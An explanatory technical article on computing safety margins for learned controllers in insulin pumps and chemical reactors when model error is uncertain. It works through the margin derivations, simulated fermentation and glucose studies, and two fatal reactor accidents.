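# Safety margins for learned controllers in insulin delivery and chemical plants when the model error is uncertain

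## What goes wrong when a controller learned on a model meets a real patient or plant?

A controller, such as a thermostat or the software that sets an insulin pump's next dose, follows a rule that turns measurements into actions. Engineers traditionally derive the rule by hand from equations. For a learned controller, a computer fits the rule, or a model the rule uses, to data, or trains the rule in a simulator. Researchers are developing learned controllers for two jobs in which a mistake can injure people: giving insulin to people with diabetes, and keeping chemical reactors and fermenters at safe temperatures and concentrations.

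In both insulin delivery and chemical processing, engineers tune the controller on a model and then run it on the real system, called the plant, which may be a patient's body or a steel tank. The plant never responds exactly as the model predicts, and nobody knows the size of this model mismatch in advance. The usual protection is to keep a margin, which process engineers call a back-off, between the value the controller predicts and the limit it must not cross, so that a moderate error does no harm.

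### The two control loops

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A closed-loop insulin system, or artificial pancreas, replaces part of that function. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components: a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin, an algorithm that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin. The cycle repeats every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*. All approved systems are hybrids, meaning the user still has to announce meals.

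The controller aims to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and its standard score is time in range, the share of time glucose stays between those limits. The lower limit is more urgent because glucose far below 70 can put a person in a coma at once, while glucose above 180 does most of its damage to the heart, kidneys and blood vessels over years.

In a chemical plant, sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and concentration, and the controller moves valves that change the flow of coolant or reactant. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, distinguish continuous processes, which run at a steady state, from batch processes, which start from the same conditions each time and end after a fixed period. In a fed-batch process, a common way to run a fermenter, operators add feed during the run but remove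 the product only at the end. Batch and fed-batch processes are harder to control because their state changes so much during a run that a linear approximation around one operating point is often inadequate.

### Where learning enters

Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model to choose actions. At each step, it searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result over the next minutes or hours, carries out only the first action, and repeats the search when a new measurement arrives. Looking ahead helps when actions take effect slowly. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomised crossover trial in which personalised MPC kept people's glucose in range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for a PID controller, an older design that responds only to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. They also note that MPC's performance can deteriorate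 when the model does not fit the individual's insulin sensitivity, meals or daily activity.

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a control rule by trial and error. The computer tries actions, collects a reward after each, and adjusts the rule to increase the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The finished rule needs no search at run time, since it maps a measurement straight to an action. The trouble lies in the trials. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, point out that an RL algorithm learning on a patient could prescribe far too much insulin before it learned better. Training therefore takes place in a simulator or on records of past treatment.

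A Gaussian process is a model, not a controller. It is fitted to measured inputs and outputs, and it predicts the output for a new input together with a variance, which is small near the data and grows with distance from them. This variance is a natural basis for a safety margin. Gaussian processes also work with small datasets, which is useful in industry because, as Himmel and colleagues note, gathering new data often means stopping production.

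Learning can supply the model inside an MPC, the control rule, or both. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) fits a Gaussian process to process data, then trains an RL rule on that model as if it were the plant.

### Kinds of mismatch

A small model makes the differences concrete. The Bergman minimal model describes glucose and insulin with very few parameters. *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics* gives the form that control engineers use:

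$$\dot G = D - XG - p_1(G-G_b)$$
$$\dot X = p_3(I-I_b) - p_2X$$
$$\dot I = u - n(I-I_b)$$

Here $G$ is blood glucose, $I$ is insulin in the blood, $u$ is the insulin from the pump and $D$ is the glucose arriving from food; the subscript $b$ marks resting levels. In this model, insulin in the blood lowers glucose only after a delay, because it must first build up $X$, the insulin active in the fluid between the cells. Bergman (2021) recalls in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation* that the model was adequate only once it included this delay.

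Parametric mismatch means that the model has the right equations but the wrong parameter values. If blood insulin holds steady, $X$ settles at $(p_3/p_2)(I-I_b)$, so a patient whose true $p_3$ is 20% above the model's value gets 20% more insulin action from the same extra insulin than the model predicts. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) sets up the same situation in a simulated reactor. The MPC has to hold temperature between 400 and 480 and reactant concentration below 0.35, using a model whose coefficients are off by 10 to 20%. For instance, the model's reaction rate is 20% too high, and the heating that the reaction causes is 15% too high.

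Structural mismatch means that the equations themselves are wrong or incomplete. The minimal model, for example, has no term for exercise. Deng and colleagues use an extended version, the Roy-Parker model, which adds three equations for how exercise makes the liver release extra glucose, tissues take up more of it, and insulin leave the blood faster. No fixed choice of $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $n$ can reproduce an effect that comes and goes with a run. Refitting on new data can correct a wrong $p_3$, but if a term is missing, it only adjusts the other parameters until the model matches recent data, and the error returns when conditions change.

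Even with a perfect model, a prediction can fail because of an outside disturbance. The standard example is an unannounced meal, when the controller computes with $D=0$ while glucose from the food is entering the blood. Predictions can also be wrong after an announced meal, since fat and protein delay and prolong the glucose rise, and users normally report only carbohydrate. For reactors, a typical disturbance is a change in the temperature of the incoming feed, which *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies at random around 66 with a standard deviation of nearly 3.

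Slow drift increases the mismatch between a model and the real system. Heat exchangers foul, equipment ages and catalysts lose activity, so a model fitted to last year's records no longer describes the plant accurately. Patients change faster than plants, since insulin sensitivity varies within a single day.

### Why errors are costly

Insulin can't be removed once the pump has delivered it. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after 1 to 2 hours, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. The sensor adds a further delay because it measures glucose in the tissue fluid, which lags behind glucose in the blood. A controller that has given too much insulin can stop the pump, but the insulin already under the skin keeps acting, and the only quick remedy is for the person to eat sugar. Doses can also pile up, because a controller that doesn't forecast far enough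 ahead will give another dose before the last one has had time to lower glucose.

In a chemical reactor, an exothermic reaction releases heat at a rate that climbs steeply with temperature, in proportion to $e^{-E/RT}$. A cooling jacket removes heat roughly in proportion to the difference between reactor and coolant temperature. Past a certain point, each extra degree increases heat release more than heat removal, and the reaction runs away.

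A 2007 accident at T2 Laboratories in Florida shows how little time a cooling failure can leave operators to respond. The recipe for a gasoline additive allowed a second heat-producing reaction to start above 390°F, only slightly above the normal production temperature. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009), the reactor burst about ten minutes after operators reported a cooling problem, killing four employees.

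The second accident happened in November 2024 at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where a vent valve stuck shut during a batch. At 2:47 pm the control computer shut off the steam and opened the cooling water. Temperature and pressure kept rising, and at 2:57 the vessel ruptured at more than three times its permitted pressure, killing two people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces the disaster to the decomposition of sugar. The staff did not know that this reaction could accelerate in this way, so neither the cooling nor the pressure relief was large enough for it.

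Neither accident involved a learned controller, but the gap in knowledge was structural in the sense above. Operating data can also fail to reveal this sort of gap. The Louisville reactor had made the same product at least four times in the preceding month without trouble, so a model fitted to those batches would not have represented the runaway.

### A margin of 15

Suppose the lower limit for glucose is 70 mg/dL and the model predicts that glucose will fall no lower than 85 mg/dL after a candidate dose. The margin is 85 − 70 = 15 mg/dL.

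If the forecast of 85 is 10 too high, glucose bottoms out at 75, still 5 above the limit of 70. If the forecast is 25 too high, glucose falls to 60, and the insulin is already acting by the time the sensor shows the drop. If the forecast is 25 too low, glucose stays above 110, but the patient could have had more insulin and spent less time above 180. Widening the margin to 25 would keep glucose from falling below 70 even when the forecast is 25 too high, but the controller would then have to reject every dose with a predicted minimum below 95.

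In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) use this reasoning in a component that checks the doses an RL controller proposes. The component penalises any dose for which predicted glucose drops below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. They also prove that if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high over the period it covers, then a dose for which predicted glucose stays at or above $70+\varepsilon$ keeps actual glucose at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

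The proof is short and sound, but its conclusion depends on an assumption about $\varepsilon$. The only way to get $\varepsilon$ is to estimate how wrong the model is, from past errors or from the model's own variance. That estimate is also uncertain, which is the central difficulty with margins for learned controllers.

Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, measured how far off such an estimate can be. They trained a neural network to forecast glucose for ten virtual adults who dosed themselves by a standard formula, and compared it with the simpler rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin system. On held-out data of the same kind, the network's root mean squared error at 30 minutes was 11.57 mg/dL, against 18.46 for Loop's forecaster. They then used each forecaster to choose mealtime doses, by predicting the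 outcome of 50 random candidates and taking the one with the lowest risk. The network's error at 30 minutes rose to 20.69, so a margin of 15 would cover the typical error in the first test but not in the second.

In the training data, insulin and carbohydrate nearly always rose together, so the network never learned their separate effects and for some inputs even predicted them in the wrong direction. A controller searching for the best dose has to evaluate combinations that the data do not contain. Four hours ahead, the network's error was 22.73 for familiar combinations and 62.83 for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's stayed near 50 for both. Time in range was 77% with the network and 86% with Loop. Lee and colleagues expect machine learning to outperform rule-based forecasters once it captures the separate effects. Their experiment shows that an error measured under one way of dosing is a poor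 guide to the error under another.

### Test beds, and what they hide

Most error estimates and safety claims come from simulators. The main one for insulin, the UVA/Padova simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, contains 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, divided equally among children, adolescents and adults. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop control. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that it simulates a day of treatment in under two seconds. *GUIDE* (2026) says that researchers develop and evaluate most RL dosing algorithms on it. Others use extended versions of the Bergman model.

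For chemical processes, *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated stirred-tank reactors, extraction columns and crystallisers, with adjustable disturbances and limits. Simulated fermenters are also common, and Mowbray and colleagues test their method on a simulated fed-batch fermenter.

Simulators are indispensable because nobody can safely test an untrained controller on a patient. But it is a mistake to evaluate a controller on the same simulator used to train it. Mowbray and colleagues observe that RL studies in process control often do this, which amounts to assuming that the model describes the plant perfectly. Such a test includes no mismatch between model and plant, so any safety margin looks sufficient.

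A second problem is what they describe as RL exploiting the mathematics of the offline model. Training pushes the controller towards whatever earns a high reward in the simulator. If the simulator overstates the cooling in part of the operating range, running hot there earns more reward than it should, and training will tend to push the controller there. Testing on the same simulator won't expose the error, because the test repeats it.

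Testing a controller on new virtual patients reveals some of the mismatch. Kwon and colleagues trained eight RL algorithms designed to respect safety limits, each on a single virtual patient per age group, and then tested them on patients left out of training. For seven of the eight, time in range fell from 83–89% on the training patients to 74–78% on the new ones, a loss of roughly 8 to 13 points. The eighth had reached only 37% on the training patients.

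That loss comes from parametric mismatch alone, because all the virtual patients obey the same equations with different numbers. The same holds for *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses 18 virtual patients for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. Testing on separate patients is much better than not doing so, but it cannot reveal an effect that the simulator lacks. The 2008 and 2013 versions of UVA/Padova had no daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity and no dawn phenomenon, the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have. In those versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Until the 2017 version added both effects, a controller could pass on all 300 virtual patients without being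 tested on either.

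## How is a margin computed from the model's own uncertainty?

Mowbray and colleagues compute margins for batch processes from the variance that a Gaussian process attaches to each of its predictions. They begin with a chance constraint, a requirement that the process respect its limits with at least a stated probability. Theirs covers every limit and every time step of the batch together:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{all limits hold at all time steps}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

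where $\alpha$ is the total risk that the operator accepts for one batch. This joint requirement is stricter than a separate one for each limit. If a process has three limits and each holds in 99% of batches, up to 3% of batches can still break at least one.

Nobody can calculate the joint probability exactly for a nonlinear process, so the derivation replaces it with a condition on the predicted state that a computer can check with simple arithmetic.

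### From an accepted risk to a distance

Each limit has the form $A_j^T x - b_j \le 0$, where $x$ lists the state variables, such as concentrations, $A_j$ gives each variable's weight in the limit, and $b_j$ is the limit's value. By Boole's inequality, the probability of breaking at least one limit is at most the sum of the probabilities of breaking each one. So the joint requirement holds if the risk of breaking limit $j$ is at most $\iota_j$ and the $\iota_j$ add up to $\alpha$. Mowbray and colleagues give each of the $n$ limits an equal share, $\iota = \alpha/n$. This split is cautious because the sum counts a batch twice if it breaks two limits.

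The next task is to turn the risk $\iota$ into a distance. Let $Z$ be the quantity under a limit, with mean $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The Cantelli-Chebyshev inequality bounds the chance that $Z$ exceeds its mean by $\delta$ or more:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]\ge\delta)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\delta^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\iota$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the margin:

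$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\;\sigma.$$

If the predicted mean stays at least $\delta$ below the limit, the probability of crossing it is at most $\iota$.

The standard deviation comes from the Gaussian process. Mowbray and colleagues fit one for each state variable, which predicts that variable one control step ahead. For a new combination $v$ of state and action, the variance of the prediction is

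$$\sigma^2(v)=k(v,v)-K_*^T\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}K_*.$$

The function $k$ specifies how similar the outputs for two inputs should be. $K$ contains the values of $k$ for pairs of training points, $K_*$ contains its values between the training points and $v$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Far from all training points, $K_*$ shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches its initial value.

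The measured outputs don't appear in this formula and affect the variance only through the settings of $k$ and $\sigma_n^2$, which the fitting procedure chooses beforehand. The variance therefore reflects where the data lie, and if $k$ is badly chosen, the variance can be small where the prediction is poor.

When a limit involves several state variables, the variance is $A_j^T\Sigma A_j$, where $\Sigma$ contains the variances of the separate models. Mowbray and colleagues fit those models independently, so $\Sigma$ leaves out any correlation between their errors, such as a tendency to overestimate biomass when underestimating nitrate.

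### Fifty-five standard deviations

Mowbray and colleagues set the total risk at 0.001 and have three limits, so $\iota$ is about 0.00033 and the factor in front of $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2999}$, or about 55. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution, 3.4 standard deviations would give the same protection. The gap between the two factors widens as the accepted risk falls:

| Risk per limit | Factor for any distribution | Factor for Gaussian errors |
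|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.033% | 54.8 | 3.4 |

Suppose a fermenter must keep its biomass below 2.6 g/L and the model's standard deviation is 0.02 g/L. The Gaussian factor gives a margin of 0.07 g/L, so the controller can plan for up to 2.53 g/L. The Cantelli-Chebyshev factor gives a margin of 1.1 g/L, which lowers the limit to 1.5 g/L and would waste much of the reactor's capacity.

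The factor is large because the inequality must hold for a distribution of any shape, including one where the error is almost zero in 2,999 batches out of 3,000 and 55 standard deviations in the remaining one. Rare equipment faults can produce errors like that, but ordinary variation in a fermenter doesn't.

Mowbray and colleagues consider the full margin too conservative and multiply it by a factor $\xi_j$ between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each limit. The condition on the predicted mean state $\bar x$ becomes

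$$A_j^T\bar x+\xi_j\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\sqrt{A_j^T\Sigma A_j}-b_j\le 0.$$

A multiplier of 0.06 would reduce the margin to its Gaussian size. The paper doesn't report the tuned values. For any value below 1, the inequality no longer guarantees the stated risk, and the claim depends on the simulated runs used to choose the multiplier.

Even the full margin falls somewhat short of the joint requirement, because the derivation divides the risk among the three limits but not among the six time steps in each of the study's batches. Each batch therefore has 18 opportunities for a violation, each with a permitted risk of 0.00033, so the proven bound for a whole batch is 0.006 instead of 0.001. Dividing the risk 18 ways would raise the factor from 55 to 134. In practice the multiplier matters far more, because the simulated runs that determine it cover whole batches.

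### Choosing the multiplier

To find the multipliers, Mowbray and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a search method for expensive trials that fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Each trial is expensive because it involves training an RL rule with one set of multipliers and simulating many batches on the model. The score for a trial is

$$(J-0.1\,\sigma_J)\,e^{-c\,(F-(1-\alpha))^2},$$

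where $J$ is the average value of the process objective, $\sigma_J$ its standard deviation, and $F$ a lower confidence bound on the share of batches that respect all limits. The exponential term is meant to pull $F$ towards the target of 0.999.

With $c=1$, the value in the study, the score favors safety only weakly. A rule with $F=0.9$, which might break a limit in one batch out of ten, would lose only about 1% of its score, so a 2% gain in output would more than make up for it. A larger $c$ gives safety more weight, but Mowbray and colleagues warn that it can make the search harder. The rule they obtained respected the limits, but the score with $c=1$ would not reliably reject a rule that broke them.

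### The variance as a penalty

The variance has a second use in training. At each step, the RL algorithm receives the reward

$$R_{t+1}-\mathrm{tr}(\zeta\,\Sigma)-\kappa\,\big\|\max(0,\;A^Tx_{t+1}+\varepsilon_t-b)\big\|,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ contains the margins after multiplication by $\xi_j$. The last term penalises any step into a margin. The middle term penalises uncertainty itself, even when no limit is near.

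The two terms guard against different errors. A margin helps when the process runs close to a limit and the model is slightly off. The uncertainty penalty makes the rule less likely to exploit the model's errors, which are often largest where data are scarce and the variance is high. In the lutein study below, the penalty for each state variable is 300 times the ratio of its predicted variance to its variance in the training data. A ratio of 1% in one variable therefore subtracts 3 points at that step, compared with a total score of about 15 for a whole batch.

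Mowbray and colleagues note that the terms can overlap, since a large variance both widens the margin and increases the penalty. The rule may then be more cautious than necessary, though tuning the multipliers can partly correct this.

Training also has to represent how uncertainty builds up over a batch. At each step of a simulated batch, the algorithm draws the next state at random from the Gaussian process's prediction and adds it to the data before predicting the following step. Each batch then follows one consistent version of the process, instead of receiving unrelated noise at every step. Over many batches, the rule is trained on many versions, including unfavourable ones.

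### A simulated lutein fermentation

Mowbray and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fed-batch culture of microalgae that produce lutein, a yellow pigment. The controller sets the light intensity and nitrate feed every 24 hours for six days. The limits are a maximum biomass concentration, a minimum nitrate concentration and a maximum ratio of lutein to biomass. The objective rewards lutein at the end of the batch and penalizes leftover nitrate and abrupt control changes.

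The training data came from 32 simulated batches with widely spread control sequences. Six parameters of the simulated plant, such as the maximum growth rate, varied at random from batch to batch, each with a standard deviation of 2.5% of its mean. Mowbray and colleagues call this 5% uncertainty. When they left out one batch at a time and forecast it from the other 31, the average error over the whole batch was 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for lutein.

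They then ran the finished rule 500 times on the Gaussian process and 500 times on the simulated plant. It respected every limit in all 1,000 runs. The average objective was 15.29 on the model and 15.23 on the plant, a difference equivalent to an error of about 0.4% in the average lutein forecast. Such close agreement would be expected if the penalty had kept the rule in familiar conditions. But the study didn't run the rule without the penalty or without the margins, so it can't show how much either contributed.

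Two conventional methods met the limits much less often. Open-loop optimisation, which fixes all the actions before the batch starts, achieved an objective between 16.61 and 16.68 but met the limits in only 5% to 7% of runs. The RL rule's objective was 8% to 9% lower than that of open-loop optimisation. Nonlinear MPC, which received a perfect measurement of the state at each step, met the limits in 15% of runs, and its objective averaged 11.58 with a standard deviation of 4.07. Its optimiser often failed to find any plan that satisfied the limits.

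These comparisons show that some margin is necessary, but they are weak evidence for this particular one. Both conventional methods used the plant's exact equations with average parameter values and allowed for no variation. The best plan on such a model often runs up to a limit, so ordinary variation carries about half the batches over it. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks don't represent the state of the art, which includes stochastic MPC methods with margins. They expect their method to compete with these but didn't test it against them. They also leave open whether the advantage came from RL or from the description of uncertainty. Testing against an MPC with equally well-tuned margins would have helped to separate the two.

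The training batches and the test runs came from the same equations with the same random variation, so the test covers parameter changes already present in the data and errors in fitting the Gaussian process. It doesn't cover a new algal strain or ageing lamps. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance will probably deteriorate if a batch starts from conditions outside the range used in training.

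### How many clean runs a probability claim needs

The target in the lutein study was a violation in at most one batch per thousand, and 500 runs without a violation are too few to show that a rule meets it. If the true probability of a violation is $p$, the chance that $S$ independent runs have no violations is $(1-p)^S$. A rule that breaks a limit in 0.5% of batches, five times the target, still has an 8% chance of completing 500 runs without a violation.

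The usual way to express this is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the highest violation rate still compatible with the results at a chosen confidence. For $S$ runs without a violation and 95% confidence, it is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^S=0.05$, or roughly $3/S$, which is 0.6% for 500 runs. The paper reports a lower bound of 1.0 on the probability of respecting the limits. This must be rounded, since 500 runs without a violation can't raise the bound above 0.994 at this confidence.

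The number of runs needed depends on the rate to be ruled out and on how many violations occur:

| Violation rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no violation | With one violation | With two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Running 3,000 six-day batches on one real reactor would take 49 years. A simulator can run them quickly, but the resulting confidence applies only to the simulator.

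If engineers tune by testing many settings and keeping one that passes, that setting may have passed by luck. With 13 settings, each checked at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one unsafe setting passes can be as high as 13%, by Boole's inequality. Engineers can avoid this problem by testing the chosen setting on a fresh set of runs after tuning.

### Margins from simulated batches

Earlier work by overlapping teams measured the spread of outcomes directly in simulation, without an inequality. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, first train an RL rule with no margins and simulate it many times with random parameters. For limit $j$ at time $t$, let $g_{j,t}$ be the amount by which a run exceeds the limit, with negative values when it stays inside. The initial margin is the distance from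 the average outcome to a bad one:

$$b^0_{j,t}=\text{quantile}_{1-\delta}(g_{j,t})-\text{mean}(g_{j,t}).$$

If $\delta=0.01$, only 1% of runs would be worse than the bad outcome. The algorithm multiplies all the initial margins by a single number, retrains the rule, and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound from new runs. It then adjusts the multiplier by bisection until the bound meets the target. Retraining is essential because a rule with a margin behaves differently from the rule that produced the initial estimate.

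The example is a simulated culture of cyanobacteria that make phycocyanin, a blue pigment. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass must not exceed 1.1%. The study aimed to keep 99% of batches within both limits, with 99% confidence. Showing this takes at least 459 runs with no violations, and the study used 500 per check. The margins reduced the final product concentration by about 8%, from 0.172 to 0.159.

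Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, give each limit its own multiplier and find the values by Bayesian optimisation in no more than 13 rounds. They studied the same culture under two conditions. In the first, the equations were known and three parameters varied with a standard deviation of 10%. In the second, a Gaussian process fitted to eight batches of noisy data replaced the equations.

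*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of RL. The algorithm trains one neural network to predict the total future reward of an action, and another for each limit to predict the worst violation at any later time in the batch. At each step, the controller picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted worst violation, plus a margin, is at most zero. The worst later violation matters because an action can be harmless now but make a violation unavoidable several steps later. Pan and colleagues compare such an action to accelerating a car towards a wall until it can no longer brake in time.

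They tested the algorithm on the phycocyanin culture and on a semi-batch reactor with a heat-producing reaction, in which the temperature had to stay below 420 K and the volume below 800 L. Both papers compare rules trained with and without margins:

| Study and process | Runs within limits, no margin | With margin | Loss in objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 51% | 100% | 2% |
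| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, model from eight batches | 24% | 97% | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues, phycocyanin | 18% | 99% | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues, semi-batch reactor | 56% | 91% | 22% |

Unlike the comparison in the lutein study, these figures isolate the effect of the margin, because the learning method is the same on both sides of each comparison. The effect is large every time, but the loss in output varies by a factor of about ten. In the phycocyanin culture, backing away from the limits reduces output very little when the model is good. In the reactor, most of the profit lies close to the temperature limit, so the same kind of protection reduces output by a fifth.

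Pan and colleagues set a target of 10% violations for the reactor because the problem was more difficult, and the rule achieved 9%. That is an improvement on nonlinear MPC without a margin, which exceeded the temperature limit in 66% of runs, but it is hard to accept as safe. At four hours per batch, a reactor in continuous use would still exceed the limit about once every two days, so a plant could use such a rule only if other equipment handled those violations safely.

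Pan and colleagues also tune their margins to the observed share of runs without violations, although they mention the confidence bound as an alternative. For phycocyanin, they observed violations in about 1% of 400 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

Quantiles follow the actual shape of the simulated errors, so they avoid the factor of 55. But extreme quantiles need many runs, since a risk of 0.033% corresponds to one run in 3,000. Mowbray and colleagues present their formula as more efficient because it provides an initial margin without any sampling, though tuning the multiplier still requires simulated batches. All of these methods also depend on a simulator with a realistic spread of errors. In their earlier paper, Petsagkourakis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generate highly accurate training data without a true model of the plant.

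### Tail risk in insulin delivery

For insulin, an average over patients can hide serious harm to a few. In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore build an MPC that gives extra weight to the worst predicted outcomes. Its model is a neural network that forecasts glucose from up to 24 hours of past glucose readings and insulin doses. They train five copies from different random starting points and measure uncertainty by the variance among the five forecasts, much as Mowbray and colleagues use the variance of a Gaussian process. They caution that this variance is not calibrated, so a given value doesn't correspond to any particular size of error.

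Every five minutes, the planner generates 64 candidate dose sequences for the next hour, keeps the best tenth, and generates new candidates around them, for eight rounds. The penalty on a sequence grows with the square of any predicted glucose excursion below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, with low glucose weighted more heavily. Two additions make the planner cautious. The first penalizes variance in the forecasts. The second, called TailMean, simulates each sequence 12 times with random disturbances, such as sensor noise and dosing errors, and scores it by the average penalty in the worst 20% of those simulations.

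This design has no explicit margin. A forecast of 71 mg/dL incurs no penalty for low glucose, whereas a margin of 15 mg/dL would make the controller reject it. TailMean indirectly discourages such forecasts, because some of the disturbed simulations will fall below 70 when the undisturbed forecast is only slightly above it. But without a required distance from 70, the design gives no probability of staying above it, and a large enough predicted benefit can outweigh the penalties.

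Zhang and colleagues tested the controller on ten virtual patients in Simglucose, an implementation of the UVA/Padova simulator. They switched each addition on and off and recorded time in range and time below 70 mg/dL. They also calculated the average time below 70 for the worst-affected fifth of patients, which in a group of ten means two people:

| Planner's objective | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time below 70, worst fifth |
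|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost only | 74.8% | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| With variance penalty | 76.2% | 4.8% | 14.6% |
| With TailMean | 76.9% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| With both | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |

Unlike in the chemical examples, caution did not reduce performance here. Time in range rose, and daily insulin use fell from 47.8 to 46.2 units. The four versions ranked in the same order under every disturbance tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the paper gives no confidence intervals for this comparison. The advantage over other cautious controllers is less clear, since the differences in time in range and time below 70 were not statistically significant against an RL controller designed for safety.

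The full version's average of 3.8% meets the usual clinical target of less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL. For the worst fifth, time below 70 was 11%, or 2.6 hours a day. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, average time below 70 rose to 9.2%, and for the worst fifth it reached 37.4%, or nine hours a day. Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL left average time in range unchanged at 77.6% but raised the worst fifth's time below 70 to 30.5%. An unannounced 90 g meal reduced time in range to 63.8% and raised peak glucose to 324 mg/dL.

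Part of the explanation may be that the planner examines so little of the tail. The worst 20% of 12 simulations is only two or three, far too few to represent a rare event. The planner also plans only one hour ahead, but rapid-acting insulin peaks one to two hours after delivery, so much of a dose's effect comes after the plan ends.

The results also depend heavily on a separate component that limits each dose to 3 units and each change between doses to 0.75 units. It altered every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.665 units. Daily insulin use of 46.2 units averages 0.16 units per five-minute step, so the average correction was about ten times the average dose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the planner's proposals and the programmed bounds were systematically mismatched. When they adapted the bounds to each patient's insulin sensitivity, the share of altered doses fell to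 72% and time below 70 fell to 3.2%. They describe the system as a preclinical method and do not claim it is clinically safe.

Zhang and colleagues separately measured how wide an error allowance needs to be. They used conformal prediction, which uses past forecast errors to set an interval that should contain a chosen share of new values, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Under normal conditions, intervals designed to contain 90% of glucose values were 48.6 mg/dL wide on average and contained 90.8%. An interval centred on the forecast would extend about 24 mg/dL below it, so the controller would have to keep forecasts above about 94 mg/dL for the whole interval to stay above 70. With unannounced meals, the intervals widened to 62.4 mg/dL but contained only 87.2% of the values.

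## What if the estimate of the model error is itself wrong?

The margins that Mowbray and colleagues computed scale with the standard deviation the model estimates. If that estimate is half the true value, the margin is half as wide as it should be, and the mistake does not show up in the later calculations.

Researchers have tried to remove this weakness in four ways. Some prove an error bound that holds for every function up to a stated complexity, and some estimate a bound from past forecast errors. Others train the controller to stay within its limits on every model within a chosen distance of the simulator, and others measure the gap between a model and something closer to reality. Each approach needs at least one number that the method itself does not provide and that is difficult to find in practice.

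### Bounding the error by the complexity of the true function

To turn a Gaussian process's standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ into a guarantee about its prediction $\mu(x)$, mathematicians treat the true function $f$ as fixed but unknown and look for a factor $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

The inequality has to hold for all inputs at once, because an algorithm that searches for the best input may settle on the one the model gets most wrong.

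Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version of $\beta$ that a computer can evaluate:

$$\beta=\|f\|_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K\right)\right)}.$$

Here $K$ again contains the kernel's values between training points, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the fit, and $R$ describes how large the measurement noise can be. An engineer can get these from the data and knowledge of the sensor. The remaining term, $\|f\|_k$, measures the complexity of the true function, which nobody knows.

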